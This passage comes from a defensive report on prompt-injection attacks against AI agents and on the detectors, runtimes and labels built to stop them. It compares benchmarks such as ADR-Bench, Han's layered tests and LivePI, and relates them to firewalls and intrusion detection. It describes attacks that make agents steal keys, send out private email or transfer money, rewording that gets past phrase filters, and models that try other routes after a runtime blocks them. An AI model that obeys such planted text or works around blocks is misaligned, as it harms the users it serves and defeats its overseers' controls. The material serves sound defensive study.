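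The best variations produce new ones for the next round. The share that survives a round, multiplied by the number of new variations per survivor, must be less than 1, so the number of candidates shrinks until the search ends. For example, if 30% survive and each produces three more, 100 candidates become 90, then 81.

Uber has open-sourced the sensor, the detector and the benchmark, but not the Explorer or the component that blocks actions. Outsiders can therefore repeat the tests of the detector but can't check how much the Explorer contributes to it.

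### ADR's test results

Li and colleagues compared ADR with three other detectors on ADR-Bench, a benchmark they built, and on 93 tasks from AgentDojo. ALRPHFS matches behaviour against 301 stored attack patterns and sends unclear cases to a language model. GuardAgent checks actions against 47 security policies. LlamaFirewall, from Meta, combines a prompt classifier with fixed rules.

| Detector | ADR-Bench attacks caught (of 42) | ADR-Bench benign tasks flagged (of 260) | AgentDojo attacks caught (of 38) | AgentDojo benign tasks flagged (of 55) | Cost and time per ADR-Bench task |
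|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADR | 28 | 0 | 38 | 3 | $0.024, 18.5 s |
| ALRPHFS | 17 | 34 | 32 | 3 | $0.001, 9.2 s |
| GuardAgent | 9 | 30 | 27 | 8 | $0.012, 9.4 s |
| LlamaFirewall | 8 | 40 | 37 | 21 | $0.459, 93.8 s |

LlamaFirewall caught nearly every attack in AgentDojo but fewer than one in five in ADR-Bench. AgentDojo tests prompt injection, while ADR-Bench covers 17 techniques and includes violations of company policy, which a prompt classifier has little chance of recognising. ADR also had some advantage on ADR-Bench, because the team that built ADR also built the benchmark and organised ADR's library around the same 17 techniques. Even so, ADR caught only one of five abuses of excessive permissions, though it caught all five attempts to get around security controls.

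The researchers then removed parts of ADR one at a time. The last two columns give approximate counts derived from their published recall and F1 scores.

| Version | Recall | F1 | Attacks caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full ADR | 0.667 | 0.800 | 28 of 42 | 0 |
| Without the first tier | 0.805 | 0.868 | 33 of 41 | 2 |
| Without source code | 0.571 | 0.676 | 24 of 42 | 5 |
| Without the technique library | 0.585 | 0.716 | 24 of 41 | 2 |
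| Without policies | 0.675 | 0.806 | 27 of 40 | 0 |

The denominators vary because some published rates are only consistent with a total of 40 or 41 attacks, which suggests a few runs were incomplete. The differences amount to a handful of attacks, so they show roughly which parts matter but not how much each one matters. Reading a tool's source code seems to have helped most, both in catching attacks and in clearing harmless sessions. Checking policies made no visible difference.

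The first tier is meant to let nothing suspicious through, but the detector caught about five more attacks when this tier was removed. The first tier had therefore cleared about a third of the 14 attacks that full ADR missed.

Li and colleagues justify the tier partly by cost, which rises from $0.024 to $0.031 per task without it, or about $70 a day at 10,000 sessions. False alarms are a stronger argument, because two in 260 benign tasks would mean about 77 a day at the same volume, each needing an analyst's time.

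### What Uber's reviewers saw

By the time of the paper, ADR had run at Uber for over ten months and reached more than 7,200 computers. Human reviewers labelled 34% of its alerts as real problems, 17% as real but harmless, and 49% as false. Most of the harmless alerts came from Uber's own security staff, who attack the company's systems to test them. ADR correctly detected the behaviour but didn't identify who was behind it. The false alarms came mainly from long, complicated sessions, such as those analysing a large codebase.

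Li and colleagues point out that many alerts labelled false were cautious escalations of sessions that did need a closer look. The labels can't show how many attacks ADR missed, because reviewers saw only the sessions it flagged.

The team also staged attacks to test whether ADR would detect them. One copied AgentFlayer, a demonstration by the security company Zenity that closely resembles the Jira example, except that a malicious email automatically creates the ticket. ADR flagged the injection, the access to credentials and the outgoing transfer.

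In a 2026 conference talk, Uber's team called prompt injection surprisingly rare in production and saw no need for further action against it. Uber's volume had by then passed 200,000 sessions a day. ADR may have missed some attacks, but it found far more problems caused by employees' and agents' mistakes. The most common problem was people sharing credentials with AI companies and tool servers. ADR found hundreds of serious exposures in 26 categories.

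Responding to these exposures with alerts had two weaknesses. People could not review all the credential alerts, and the hourly sensor often reported a leak too late. Running the sensor more often would have shortened the delay but not prevented the leaks, because a secret leaves the company as soon as a user submits the prompt.

Uber therefore added its check on prompts, using hooks that Cursor and Claude Code had introduced in late 2025. The check, which doesn't use a language model, looks for text in the format of known credentials and for strings that are unusually random, as passwords and keys tend to be. Across hundreds of thousands of sessions it flagged 212 different strings, and 206 of them were real credentials, a precision of 97.2%.

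The check works well because credentials have recognisable forms. Nobody counted the secrets in the prompts it let through, so the number it missed is unknown. It couldn't recognise a confidential business plan, which is the kind of content PolicyGuard's language model looks for. It also might not stop the Jira attack, in which the agent reads the key from a file and the user never types it. In their talk, Li and colleagues called for more guardrails that intervene before an agent acts.

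### How many alarms are real?

When attacks are rare, even a false positive rate far below ALRPHFS's 13% can produce many more false alarms than real ones. If 10 of 10,000 daily sessions are attacks, a detector with ADR's recall of 0.667 and a false positive rate of 1% would flag about 7 attacks and 100 harmless sessions a day.

- Real alarms: 10 × 0.667 ≈ 7
- False alarms: 9,990 × 0.01 ≈ 100
- Share of alarms that are real: 6.7 / (6.7 + 99.9) ≈ 6%

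Raising recall to 100% would add only three real alarms. Lowering the false positive rate has a much larger effect.

| False positive rate | False alarms per day | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100 | 6% |
| 0.1% | 10 | 40% |
| 0.01% | 1 | 87% |
| 0.001% | 0.1 | 99% |

Axelsson (1999) concluded that false alarms, not missed attacks, limit the usefulness of systems that detect intruders on computer networks, and that a detector might need a false alarm rate of about 1 in 100,000. Prompt injection detectors have the same problem. *PIDS-Bench* (2026) examined one that ranked attacks above benign inputs almost perfectly. Its precision was 0.893 with nine benign inputs for every attack, but 0.070 with 999. Current general-purpose models also have false positive rates far above Axelsson's figure. In *BrowseSafe++* (2026), a test of injection detection on web pages, Claude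 Opus 5.5 had the lowest false positive rate among the leading models and still flagged about 4–5% of benign pages.

It also matters whether a rate is per session or per step. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (2026) reports both, because a detector that screens every tool output can be wrong many times in one task. ADR-Bench tasks average 28.5 tool calls. If a detector wrongly flagged 1% of tool results and its errors were independent, about a quarter of benign sessions of that length would contain a false alarm. At auto mode's rate of 0.4% per tool call, about 11% would. The payroll company Gusto found that about 10% of its auto mode sessions include a refusal. Anthropic cites this as evidence that the classifier does useful work, but false alarms alone could produce a rate of that size.

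ADR raised no false alarms on 260 benign tasks, which is still consistent with a false-alarm rate of up to about 1.2% at 95% confidence. If the true rate were p, the chance of seeing no false alarms would be (1 − p)^260, which falls to 5% when p is about 3/260.

Even this limit applies only to tasks like those in the benchmark, which were not sampled from production. Li and colleagues adapted some from other benchmarks and had GPT-4 write others, while the sessions that caused false alarms at Uber were long and messy. But a third of Uber's alerts were real, compared with 6% in the example, so either ADR's false positive rate in production is well below 1% or real problems are more common than one session in a thousand. Both could be true, given how often employees exposed credentials.

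An operator can reduce false alarms by raising the threshold, which means missing more attacks, or by waiting for more evidence. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* proposes waiting-time policies as an alternative to acting on every signal or ignoring them all. Waiting is reasonable when the next step is an analyst's review, but it doesn't help when the agent's next step is a web request that sends stolen keys to an attacker.

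### Reviewing the alerts

Human reviewers make mistakes too. *SIR-Bench* (2026), a test of AI agents that investigate security alerts, cites operational data suggesting that experienced analysts under time pressure recognise 85–90% of real incidents and correctly dismiss 70–80% of false ones. At those rates, the company in the example, with its 7 real and 100 false alarms, would pursue about 6 real incidents and 20 to 30 false ones each day, and would dismiss roughly one real attack that the detector had caught.

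An AI agent can take over part of this work. The agent in *SIR-Bench* recognised 461 of 475 real incidents (97.1%) and correctly dismissed 234 of 319 false alarms (73.4%). These were general security alerts, not alerts about AI agents. At the same rate, it would still escalate about 27 of the example's 100 false alarms.

Companies may also be slow to let such an agent close alerts unsupervised. *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (2026) describes an AI assistant that researchers built for a security operations centre, whose analysts used it on real alerts for four months. The analysts still had to close each case themselves and remained responsible for the decision even if the assistant gave them wrong information.

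## Which layers stop attacks when they are tested?

Suppose a company tests two agents on the poisoned Jira ticket and neither leaks a key. One agent's model ignored the hidden instruction. The other's model tried to read the key, but the runtime blocked it. Both agents have an attack success rate of 0%, but only the second test showed that the runtime can stop the theft when the model follows the hidden instruction. This matters if the company later switches to a model that is more likely to follow such instructions. The company also can't tell from the rate which layer to strengthen when an attack succeeds.

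### Four outcomes in place of one

*Measuring LLM Agent Defenses by Layer* (Han, 2026) separates these cases by recording every exchange between an agent and its model at a gateway. The recording shows what the model proposed, and neither the agent nor the attacker can edit it. A second AI agent, the judge, reads the recording and assigns the attack to one of four classes.

Han tested three agent programs (Hermes Agent, OpenClaw and Claude Code), each with five models from Chinese companies, for 15 combinations. The attacks arrived over Agent2Agent (A2A), a standard that lets one agent send tasks to another, and were meant to obtain decoy files that Han had planted. Han ran three versions of the attack 20 times each against every combination, for a total of 900 cases. Han used another 100 cases to test the effect of labels.

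| Class | What happened | What stopped the attack | Cases (of 900) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The model refused, or did only the harmless part of the task | Model | 451 (50.1%) |
| B | The model began the malicious part, then stopped by itself | Model | 124 (13.8%) |
| C | The model complied, but the runtime blocked the action | Runtime | 82 (9.1%) |
| D | The attacker obtained sensitive information | Nothing | 243 (27.0%) |

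An ordinary success rate would include only the 27% in the last row. The other rows show that the models stopped 575 attacks and the runtimes stopped 82. Comparing those counts understates the runtimes' effectiveness, because a runtime can block an attack only when the model complies. That happened in 325 cases, and the runtimes blocked a quarter of them.

The agents differed in ways that the success rate hides.

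| Agent (300 cases each) | Model refused (class A) | Attack succeeded (class D) |
|---|---|---|
| Hermes Agent | 69% | 12% |
| OpenClaw | 35% | 24% |
| Claude Code | 46% | 45% |

Models refused less often in OpenClaw than in Claude Code, yet fewer attacks on OpenClaw succeeded. In one version of the attack, the model Kimi K2.7 Code complied with the attacker in every OpenClaw run, but OpenClaw blocked the action, so the attack's success rate was 0%. The same attack succeeded against this model in 35% of runs in Hermes and 100% in Claude Code. Someone who saw only the OpenClaw result might have credited the model with stopping the attack. These results are weak evidence about Claude Code as most people use it, because it doesn't support A2A itself and ran other companies' models in these tests.

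Only one of the 15 combinations, OpenClaw with GLM-5.3, withstood all three versions of the attack. Han attributes the small number of class C cases partly to how the models responded when a runtime refused an action: they often tried another route to the same result. Blocking one route is therefore weak protection if others stay open. A rule about an effect, such as one that stops every program from reading a folder, covers more routes than a rule about a single tool.

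The boundary between classes B and C is the least certain part of the count, because Han didn't define it strictly. The judge classified each of the 900 cases twice and gave the same class both times in 806 of them. A person settled the other 94. The figure for successful attacks is more certain, because the judge recognised every success in a sample of 90 cases that people also classified.

The percentages don't estimate how often real attacks succeed, because Han designed the attacks to produce a spread of outcomes, not to succeed as often as possible. Han also tested each combination against each version only 20 times, and models sometimes gave different answers to identical input. Even a result of 0 in 20 is consistent with a true success rate of up to about 14%.

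### Labelling content by its channel

Models refused most often in Hermes, possibly because of the label it put before every message from another agent. In the recordings, this label warned the model that the message was untrusted and told it not to follow embedded instructions or disclose secrets. OpenClaw's label only stated where the message came from, and Claude Code added no label.

Han tested the effect by changing labels inside Hermes while keeping the same model, DeepSeek V4 Pro. The test covered messages from other agents and two sources that none of the three agents labelled, tool descriptions and memory. For the memory test, Han planted the record of an earlier successful attack in the agent's memory. Each condition had 20 runs.

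| Channel | Attack success without a warning | With a warning |
|---|---|---|
| Messages from other agents | 60% | 0% |
| Tool descriptions | 95% | 0% |
| Memory containing the planted record | 35% | 0% |

Attaching a short text label to a channel changed the outcome without changing the model or the tool rules. Such labels take little work to add, and the runtime can apply them to everything that arrives through a channel without judging each item.

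Several features of the test probably make the effect look larger than it would usually be. Han chose the combination of model and attack for which the three agents had differed most. In the test of messages from other agents, the warning was compared with a reassuring label that called the message routine. All 1,000 cases in the study were attacks, so an agent that refused every request from another agent would have scored just as well, even though it would have been useless for delegated work.

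An attacker who knows about the labels might also try to forge them, which Han leaves to future work. The model may also ignore a label, since it is still just text. Ye and colleagues found that a passage's style can outweigh the tags that mark its source, so a warning that works on one set of attacks may fail on messages written to sound like the user.

### LivePI and the strictest verdict

In *LivePI*, Zhao, Bhaskar and Dobriban (2026) tested indirect prompt injection under more realistic conditions by running OpenClaw on a cloud server with working test accounts for email, WhatsApp, Telegram and Slack, and a cryptocurrency wallet holding a small balance. They ran all 169 attacks against five models. The attacks had five goals, such as sending a summary of private emails to a stranger, turning off the firewall or transferring money.

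| Entry point | Attacks | Lowest success rate | Highest success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group chats | 15 | 100% | 100% |
| Code repositories | 4 | 50% | 100% |
| Local documents | 50 | 0% | 50% |
| Email | 50 | 2% | 20% |
| Online tutorials | 50 | 0% | 20% |
| All | 169 | 10.7% | 29.6% |

Claude Opus 4.6 obeyed the smallest share of attacks overall and Gemini 3.1 Pro the largest, but every model obeyed every attack in a group chat. The researchers inspected OpenClaw's code and found that it passed messages from any group member to the model in the same role as the owner's messages, while it marked web pages and emails as tool results. This fits Han's finding that labels matter, but it isn't a clean test of labels because the group-chat attacks were direct requests and most of the others hid instructions inside a document.

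Zhao and colleagues then added two layers of defence as an OpenClaw plugin. The content layer scans the prompt before the model reads it, using fixed patterns for six kinds of suspicious text, such as attempts to override earlier instructions or to claim an administrator's authority. The policy layer examines each proposed tool call and allows it, sends it to a person for review or blocks it. Its decision depends on the tool, its parameters, the destination, the estimated cost, the content layer's verdict and whether the session has already accessed secrets. The researchers added seven rules for the sensitive resources in their test, including the wallet, the firewall and the email account.

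When rules return different verdicts, the policy layer applies the strictest one. Suppose the agent in the Jira attack has read a private key and now proposes a web request. One rule might allow the request because the tool is permitted, another might require review because the session has accessed a secret, and a third might block it because the command resembles a known way of hiding data. The policy layer would block the request. An attacker therefore has to satisfy every rule, but no rule can correct another's false alarm. Claude Code's auto mode, by contrast, blocks an action only if both stages of its classifier flag it.

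With GPT-5.3-Codex, the only model tested with the defence, successful attacks fell from 46 of 169 to none. The defence also interfered little with ordinary work. Across 123 benign tasks, the agent made 899 tool calls, of which the policy layer sent eight to review and blocked one. These interruptions affected 1% of calls and at most about 7% of tasks.

Zhao and colleagues report only the combined result for both layers, so the test can't show whether the content layer was needed. The four repository attacks work through code and contain no instructions for a prompt scanner to find, so the policy layer probably stopped them on its own.

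The 0% may also overstate the protection. The undefended model had already resisted 123 of the attacks, so only 46 tested the defence, and stopping all 46 is consistent with a true miss rate of up to about 6%. The researchers wrote their seven extra rules with these attacks in mind and don't claim general protection. A call sent to review also counts as stopped, but the attack goes ahead if the reviewer approves it, and the paid testers in Anthropic's experiment approved most of the dangerous commands they saw.

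### What rewording does to coverage

Zhao and colleagues' patterns match suspicious wording, which an attacker can change. In *Which Defense Closes Which Threat?*, Maiorano (2026) measured how much rewording matters and which kind of defence covers which risk in OWASP's list for language model applications. The targets were four small programs that imitate a chatbot. The first had no defences, the second had a filter for known attack phrases, and the third had usage limits on answer length, choice of model and requests per second. The fourth combined all of these defences with a login for the list of tools and a filter that removes credentials from text.

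A scanner sent 17 kinds of attack to each program and counted the weaknesses it found.

| OWASP risk | No defences | Phrase filter | Usage limits | All defences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | 12 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Sensitive information disclosure | 9 | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Excessive agency | 6 | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| System prompt leakage | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Unbounded consumption | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 |

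The phrase filter removed two risks completely and had no effect on the other three. A company that looked only at prompt injection would have thought its defence was perfect. The zeros for excessive agency (here, tools that anyone can reach) appear only in the last column because only a login addresses that risk.

The scanner sent requests faster than the usage limit of five per second, so the program rejected many of them without examining what they meant. This is why usage limits seem to cover four of the five risks. When Maiorano later sent a larger set of 60 attack prompts slowly enough to stay under the limit, the usage limits blocked none. They would not hinder an attacker who waits between requests, unless the attacker is trying to run up the victim's costs.

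For the rewording test, Maiorano had Gemini 2.5 Flash write five new versions of each of the 60 prompts that kept the intent but avoided the telltale words.

| Attacks blocked by the phrase filter | Original wording | Reworded |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | 4 of 20 (20%) | 5 of 100 (5%) |
| System prompt leakage | 2 of 8 (25%) | 0 of 40 |
| All five risks | 6 of 60 (10%) | 5 of 300 (2%) |

The filter had removed every prompt injection finding in the scanner's test, but it caught only a fifth of the original attacks in the larger set, before any rewording. Most of the loss therefore came from the wider range of attacks, and rewording them removed most of the remaining detections. The counts are small, and Maiorano checked only 15 of the 300 reworded versions by hand to make sure they kept the original intent. If some had become harmless, letting them through would have been correct.

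Maiorano concludes that rewording an attack doesn't help it get past usage limits. This should be true by design, since the limits don't depend on wording, but the slow test can't confirm it because the limits blocked nothing even before the rewording.

The program with all the defences blocked as many prompts as the phrase filter alone, 6 of the originals and 5 of the reworded ones. Its other controls protect the tool list, the budget and the content of replies, so none of them could block a chat message. Maiorano then put a real model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, behind the same defences and got the same counts. These counts don't show whether the model's safety training helped, because the test recognised a block only by an error code or one fixed refusal phrase. Any refusal in Gemini's own words would have counted as a successful attack. Han's classes would have separated those refusals from real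 successes.

### Why miss rates don't simply multiply

Layers often fail on the same attacks, so three layers that each miss 10% of attacks can together miss more than the 0.1% they would miss if they failed independently.

If three layers each miss 100 of 1,000 attacks, the vendor's figure implies that about one attack gets past all three. But suppose that 50 of the attacks use a style of wording that no layer recognises. Each layer still misses 100 attacks, so testing the layers one at a time gives the same results. Yet at least 50 attacks get past all three, about fifty times as many as multiplying the miss rates implies.

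The useful number is the share of attacks that a layer stops among those that got past the layers before it. For two layers, the correct calculation is:

P(both miss) = P(first misses) × P(second misses, given that the first missed)

In Maiorano's test with the original wording, the phrase filter missed 54 of 60 prompts and the added controls stopped none of those 54, so the second factor was 1. In Han's main test, the runtimes stopped 25% of the attacks that the models had carried out, so the second factor was 0.75. The share stopped varied widely around that average. With Kimi as the model, OpenClaw stopped everything in one version of the attack, while Claude Code stopped nothing.

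Multiplying two layers' miss rates can also overestimate how many attacks get past both. PRISM's policy rules caught the tool-abuse cases that its text scanner couldn't address, so the two together missed far fewer attacks than this calculation would suggest. Layers that use different evidence are more likely to complement each other this way than two language models that read the same text. Testers can check this by running the layers together and recording which ones would have stopped each attack.

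### Attackers who adapt and try again

None of these three studies let attackers learn from their failures. Han kept the steps of each attack fixed. Zhao and colleagues picked ten of their techniques from 77 candidates after trial runs, but they didn't repeat the attacks or rewrite them to get past the defence. Maiorano's rewording model got no feedback on which versions the filter had blocked. Real attackers can adapt and try again, so the studies probably understate what a determined attacker would achieve.

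AI developers have published tests with more persistent attackers. Anthropic tested agents that operate a web browser, with and without added safeguards around the model. An automated attacker had 100 attempts in each test environment and could adapt to the results.

| Model | No added safeguards | Earlier safeguards | Improved safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 13.8% | 10.7% | 2.0% |
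| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 13.8% | 10.8% | 1.9% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 12.0% | 11.1% | 2.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 8.0% | 7.6% | 1.4% |

Each figure is based on roughly 2,200 to 3,200 attempts. The earlier safeguards made so little difference to Opus 4.5 that chance could explain it. The improved ones stopped about four-fifths or slightly more of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded, depending on the model. Adaptive testing has shown that safeguards can sharply reduce an attacker's success without ending it, and that some have almost no effect.

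Safeguards stop four-fifths of browser attacks, but they can help much less in other settings. In a test of Opus 4.6 with a graphical interface, reported by VentureBeat, they cut the attack success rate after 200 attempts by only about a quarter, from 78.6% to 57.1%.

The same test shows that repeated attempts, like layers, are not independent. A single attempt without safeguards succeeded 17.8% of the time. If attempts were independent, an attacker would succeed 98% of the time within 20 attempts. The actual rate after 200 attempts was much lower, which suggests that attacks almost always failed on some tasks and quickly succeeded on others. The average success rate can therefore be low even when an attacker can reliably exploit a few tasks.

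Newer models resist prompt injection much better. *Prompt Injection Robustness*, a summary of Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports a test with 19 scenarios in which single attempts succeeded 0.1% of the time against Mythos Preview and about 18% of the time against Opus 4.6. The rate for Mythos Preview stayed near zero even after 100 attempts. Gray Swan ran the test with the UK government's AI Security Institute.

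Anthropic reports that, in tests of agent safety, Opus 5 improved most over its predecessor, Opus 4.8, at resisting prompt injection. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that the attack success rate after 15 attempts fell from 5.5% to 2.0% in a general test by Gray Swan, and that no attack succeeded in 129 browser scenarios.

Like the 0% in the Jira example, that last result doesn't by itself show whether the model ignored the attacks or a safeguard caught them. This matters because only the model's own resistance would carry over to an agent that runs without Anthropic's safeguards. Even for attacks of the same kind, no successes in 129 scenarios is also consistent with a true success rate of up to about 2.3%.

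Models are harder to compare when the tests change. For example, Anthropic assessed Sonnet 5's improvement over Sonnet 4.6 partly with a new benchmark. The company has released stronger models since Opus 5, and the system card Mowshowitz reviewed in November (*Fable and Mythos 5.2*, 2026) again has a section on prompt injection in agents.

One of defenders' two main replies to persistent attackers is that failed attempts reveal the attacker. Zhao and colleagues' policy layer blocks all further calls in a session after too many have been blocked, and Claude Code similarly hands control to the user after repeated refusals. These limits work well against an attacker who keeps trying in one conversation, but less well against someone who plants a web page that thousands of agents read, because each agent's session contains only one attempt.

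The other response is to assume that some attacks will succeed and limit what they can do. OpenAI has conceded that prompt injection may never be fully solved, according to The Decoder. In guidance published in March 2026, as summarised by the security company Penligent, OpenAI compares the most effective attacks to social engineering, the manipulation of people through plausible requests. Companies don't expect employees to recognise every fraud, so they limit how much money one person can transfer. OpenAI recommends designing agents the same way, so that an attacker who fools the model still can't do much damage.

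## How do these designs compare with firewalls, intrusion detection and endpoint detection?

Security teams relied on imperfect detectors long before AI agents existed. Web application firewalls search website traffic for attacks, intrusion detection systems look for signs of a break-in on a network or computer, and endpoint detection tools gather evidence from a company's laptops and servers. Agent defences draw on all three, but agents often violate the assumptions about normal behaviour built into the older tools.

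### Web application firewalls

A network firewall filters traffic mainly by address and basic protocol information. An attack typed into a web form gets past it because it arrives as a well-formed request from an ordinary address. A web application firewall (WAF) therefore checks the contents of requests too. *Machine learning-assisted virtual patching of web applications* (2018) describes a WAF as software that inspects all traffic between a web server and its clients.

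ModSecurity, a widely used open-source web application firewall, normally relies on OWASP's Core Rule Set, a collection of signatures of known attacks. Each rule has a severity score. According to *ModSec-Learn* (2024), the scores are guesswork, the rules describe attacks but not legitimate traffic, and some rules overlap or interfere with each other. PRISM's text rules have a similar weakness. *ModSec-Learn* kept the rules but used machine learning to set their weights, which improved the detection rate by more than 45% at a false positive rate of 1%. A developer with a record of ordinary agent work could try the same with agent rules.

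A web application firewall (WAF) relies on attacks having a recognisable form. SQL injection has one because the attacker's text must contain code the database will run. In *Protecting Web Applications using a Multimodal AI-based System* (2026), a scanner sent 901 SQL injections to a test website behind ModSecurity's default rules, which caught 792 (87.9%). Maiorano's phrase filter for chatbots caught only a tenth of attack prompts, and fewer when the prompts were reworded. The tests aren't directly comparable, but English lets an attacker phrase the same request in many ways. Web developers can also fix the underlying flaw and keep the WAF as a backup, whereas agent developers have to rely more on a weaker filter.

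As an alternative, the 2018 paper suggests learning what legitimate input looks like for each application and flagging anything else. This could work for structured tool parameters, such as an amount or an account number, but would work less well for the body of an email, where almost anything is legitimate.

### The Generative Application Firewall

*Introducing the Generative Application Firewall (GAF)* (Vendrell Farreny, Jordà Roca et al., January 2026) proposes a counterpart to the WAF for applications built on language models. All seven authors work for NeuralTrust, which sells security products for such applications. They argue that companies now run prompt filters, data masking and other guardrails separately, and that a single enforcement point should coordinate them. A GAF sits between users and the application, and it also intercepts an agent's tool calls and filters the results.

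| Layer | What it checks | Example of an attack |
|---|---|---|
| Network | Request rates and source addresses | A flood of prompts |
| Access | Who the user is and which tools their role permits | A hijacked session |
| Syntactic | The format, length and encoding of inputs, outputs and tool calls | Instructions disguised by an unusual encoding |
| Semantic | The meaning of a single prompt or tool parameter | A well-known jailbreak (a prompt that makes a model ignore its safety training) |
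| Context | The history of the conversation and of tool use | A forbidden request built up over several harmless-looking turns |

The GAF applies these layers in a loop with four phases:

1. **Admission.** Before the model or a tool runs, the GAF checks the user's identity, request rate, format and tool permissions.
2. **Generation.** It forwards the permitted request and monitors the model's output and the tool results as they arrive.
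3. **Intervention.** If something breaks a policy, it removes the offending part, switches to a safe response or cuts off the output.
4. **Post-action.** It logs what happened and updates the session history for later turns.

The GAF can respond in four ways. It can block a request, a tool call or the rest of an answer in progress, redact part of an output, redirect the interaction to a safe answer or another workflow, or alert someone without stopping anything. If a detector breaks down, the GAF should fall back on stricter policies or human review rather than fail open.

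Vendrell Farreny and colleagues list five differences from a WAF:

- A GAF interprets language, while a WAF matches patterns.
- It remembers earlier turns, while a WAF judges each request alone.
- It can control a continuous stream of output, while a WAF expects short requests and replies.
- It can edit part of a response, while a WAF allows or blocks the whole.
- It looks for suspicious behaviour in open-ended dialogue, while a WAF deals with clicks and forms.

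The first two matter most for agents and are the hardest to deliver. The paper calls the context layer the main challenge and says it often needs another language model to analyse the history. An attacker's text could mislead that model too.

The paper proposes an architecture but reports no test of how well it works. It recommends that companies test such an architecture with single-turn and multi-turn attacks and report precision, recall, false positive rate and added delay. The delay is measured only until the model starts to answer, so it excludes the time spent checking the rest of the output. The paper also proposes rating products from one to five stars, with one star for each layer a product fully covers, provided the lower layers are in place. Two products with the same controls could earn the same rating but catch very different shares of attacks.

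The paper's main example is a user who tries to trick a chatbot into explaining how to build a bomb. In the Jira attack, the user is honest and the hostile text comes from a ticket. A GAF could scan the ticket when the tool server returns it, but it could stop the agent from reading the private key only if the agent's file tool also went through the GAF.

### Intrusion detection

A WAF can refuse a request, whereas the first intrusion detection systems were designed to notice that something had gone wrong. *An Intrusion-Detection Model* (Denning, 1987) proposed monitoring a computer's audit records, which log who did what, for abnormal patterns. The system keeps statistical profiles of how each subject, such as a user, normally behaves towards objects such as files, and uses rules to compare new activity with those profiles. It can detect attacks that nobody knew about in advance, but only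 if the intruder behaves differently from the legitimate user.

Scarfone and Mell's *Guide to Intrusion Detection and Prevention Systems (IDPS)* (first released by the US standards agency NIST in 2007) classifies these systems mainly by the events they monitor. Network-based systems monitor traffic, and host-based systems monitor a single machine. A network sensor provides little information about an agent. According to *Detecting Shadow AI*, the sensor can detect an encrypted connection to a model provider but not which program opened it, and an agent that runs its model locally may produce no outside traffic.

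Host-based detection gives agents more to build on. Forrest, Hofmeyr and colleagues (1996), in *A Sense of Self for Unix Processes*, profiled programs by the order of their system calls. Their method records which calls follow which within a short window. Suppose a program normally makes these eight calls:

open, read, mmap, mmap, open, getrlimit, mmap, close

With a window that looks three calls ahead, the database lists the calls that can follow each call at each of the three positions. For example, "read" or "getrlimit" can come directly after "open". If the fourth call changes from "mmap" to "open", four of the 18 pairs in the new sequence are missing from the database, a mismatch of 22%.

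The researchers built a profile of sendmail, a program that delivers email, from 112 test messages. These produced over 1.5 million system calls but only about 1,500 distinct patterns, almost all of which appeared within the first 3,000 calls. Other programs, such as a web server, mismatched this profile by about 5–32%. Seven traces of successful attacks on sendmail and a printing program mismatched by only 0.3% to 4.2%. A harmless fault, in which two accounts forwarded mail to each other forever, scored 1.8%. Three of the attacks scored lower than this fault, so no single threshold would have separated attacks from errors. The profile was also based on artificial messages. Hofmeyr, Forrest and Somayaji addressed this limit in 1998 by also recording normal behaviour on systems in real use.

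The method relies on a program's code staying the same, so that its system calls follow a consistent order. An agent's code may be just as fixed, but the model generates its commands, which change with every task. An agent might compile software in one session and delete old files in the next. A profile broad enough to allow both would also allow many attacks, and a narrow one would raise constant false alarms, as Falco's default rules did in ACE.

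Profiles might still suit an agent with one narrow job, such as sorting invoices, or an individual tool server whose code doesn't change. If a currency converter suddenly opens a key file, profiling should detect it.

### Endpoint detection and response

*An Empirical Assessment of Endpoint Security Systems* (Karantzas and Patsakis, 2021) traces the term endpoint detection and response (EDR) to Anton Chuvakin in 2013. In EDR, sensors on each machine send records to a central database, where software links events that might look harmless on their own. Traditional antivirus software looks for known malicious files, while EDR also raises alerts about suspicious behaviour and can remove some threats. EDR also produces many false alarms, and busy analysts may never look at low-priority alerts.

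MITRE, a US research organisation, has tested EDR products since 2018 by imitating known hacking groups. Shen, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Decoding the MITRE Engenuity ATT&CK Enterprise Evaluation*, analysed the first four rounds of testing. In the 2022 round, half of the 30 products recorded more than about 85% of the attack steps. However, a product can record a step without recognising it as an attack. After an earlier round, the security company CrowdStrike claimed to have detected all 20 steps. Those steps were made up of 174 smaller ones, and its product recorded 152 and raised no alarm for 88.

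Twenty-two vendors also took part in nine tests of whether their products would block an attack. Depending on the test, 52.9% to 95.5% of the products succeeded. Only 12 of the 22 blocked a two-step attack that copied system information, as an administrator might. Shen and colleagues conclude that isolated steps don't provide enough evidence for a product to act. But waiting for more evidence delays the response. In another test, about half of the products acted only once the attacker's program was already collecting information. The tests covered only attack steps, so they don't show how often the more aggressive products would interrupt real administrators.

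Uber's ADR closely follows the endpoint detection and response (EDR) model but also collects the user's prompts and the agent's reasoning, because an EDR tool records that an agent wrote a file but not what led it to do so. Agents also leave even less time to detect an attack, since the Jira theft takes only three turns.

Shen and colleagues also found no evidence that products used an attack on one machine to improve their defence of the next. Agent defenders have good reason to use each attack this way, because thousands of agents may read the same planted web page. After an alert from one agent, the company could block that page for all the others.

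### The same action, right or wrong

Agent defences need sensors, triage and a way to connect events, just as these older systems do. The older idea of an anomaly is harder to reuse. Forrest and colleagues acknowledged that their method would probably miss an intruder who used another person's account. A hijacked agent always presents this problem because it runs under the right account, on the right machine, in an approved program.

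*Detecting Shadow AI* describes a related problem in finding unapproved agents. It argues that every agent has a "behavioural twin", the same program connected to a service that isn't AI, and that the pattern of processes and connections can't distinguish the two. In a test on one workstation with 12 synthetic agents and nine benign workloads, two rules based on behaviour alone flagged every twin. The paper's own detector, which also identifies the remote service, flagged no twins and found every agent in most runs.

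Attacks can also resemble legitimate tasks. If an employee asks an agent to install an SSH key on a new server, the agent reads a private file and contacts another machine, much as it does in the Jira theft. The two cases differ in what the user asked for and who owns the destination, but the pattern of files and connections shows neither.

The older sensors can still be useful. In tests by King and colleagues, system calls helped detectors that were trained on examples of agent sessions, including attacks, instead of treating every departure from a fixed profile as suspicious.

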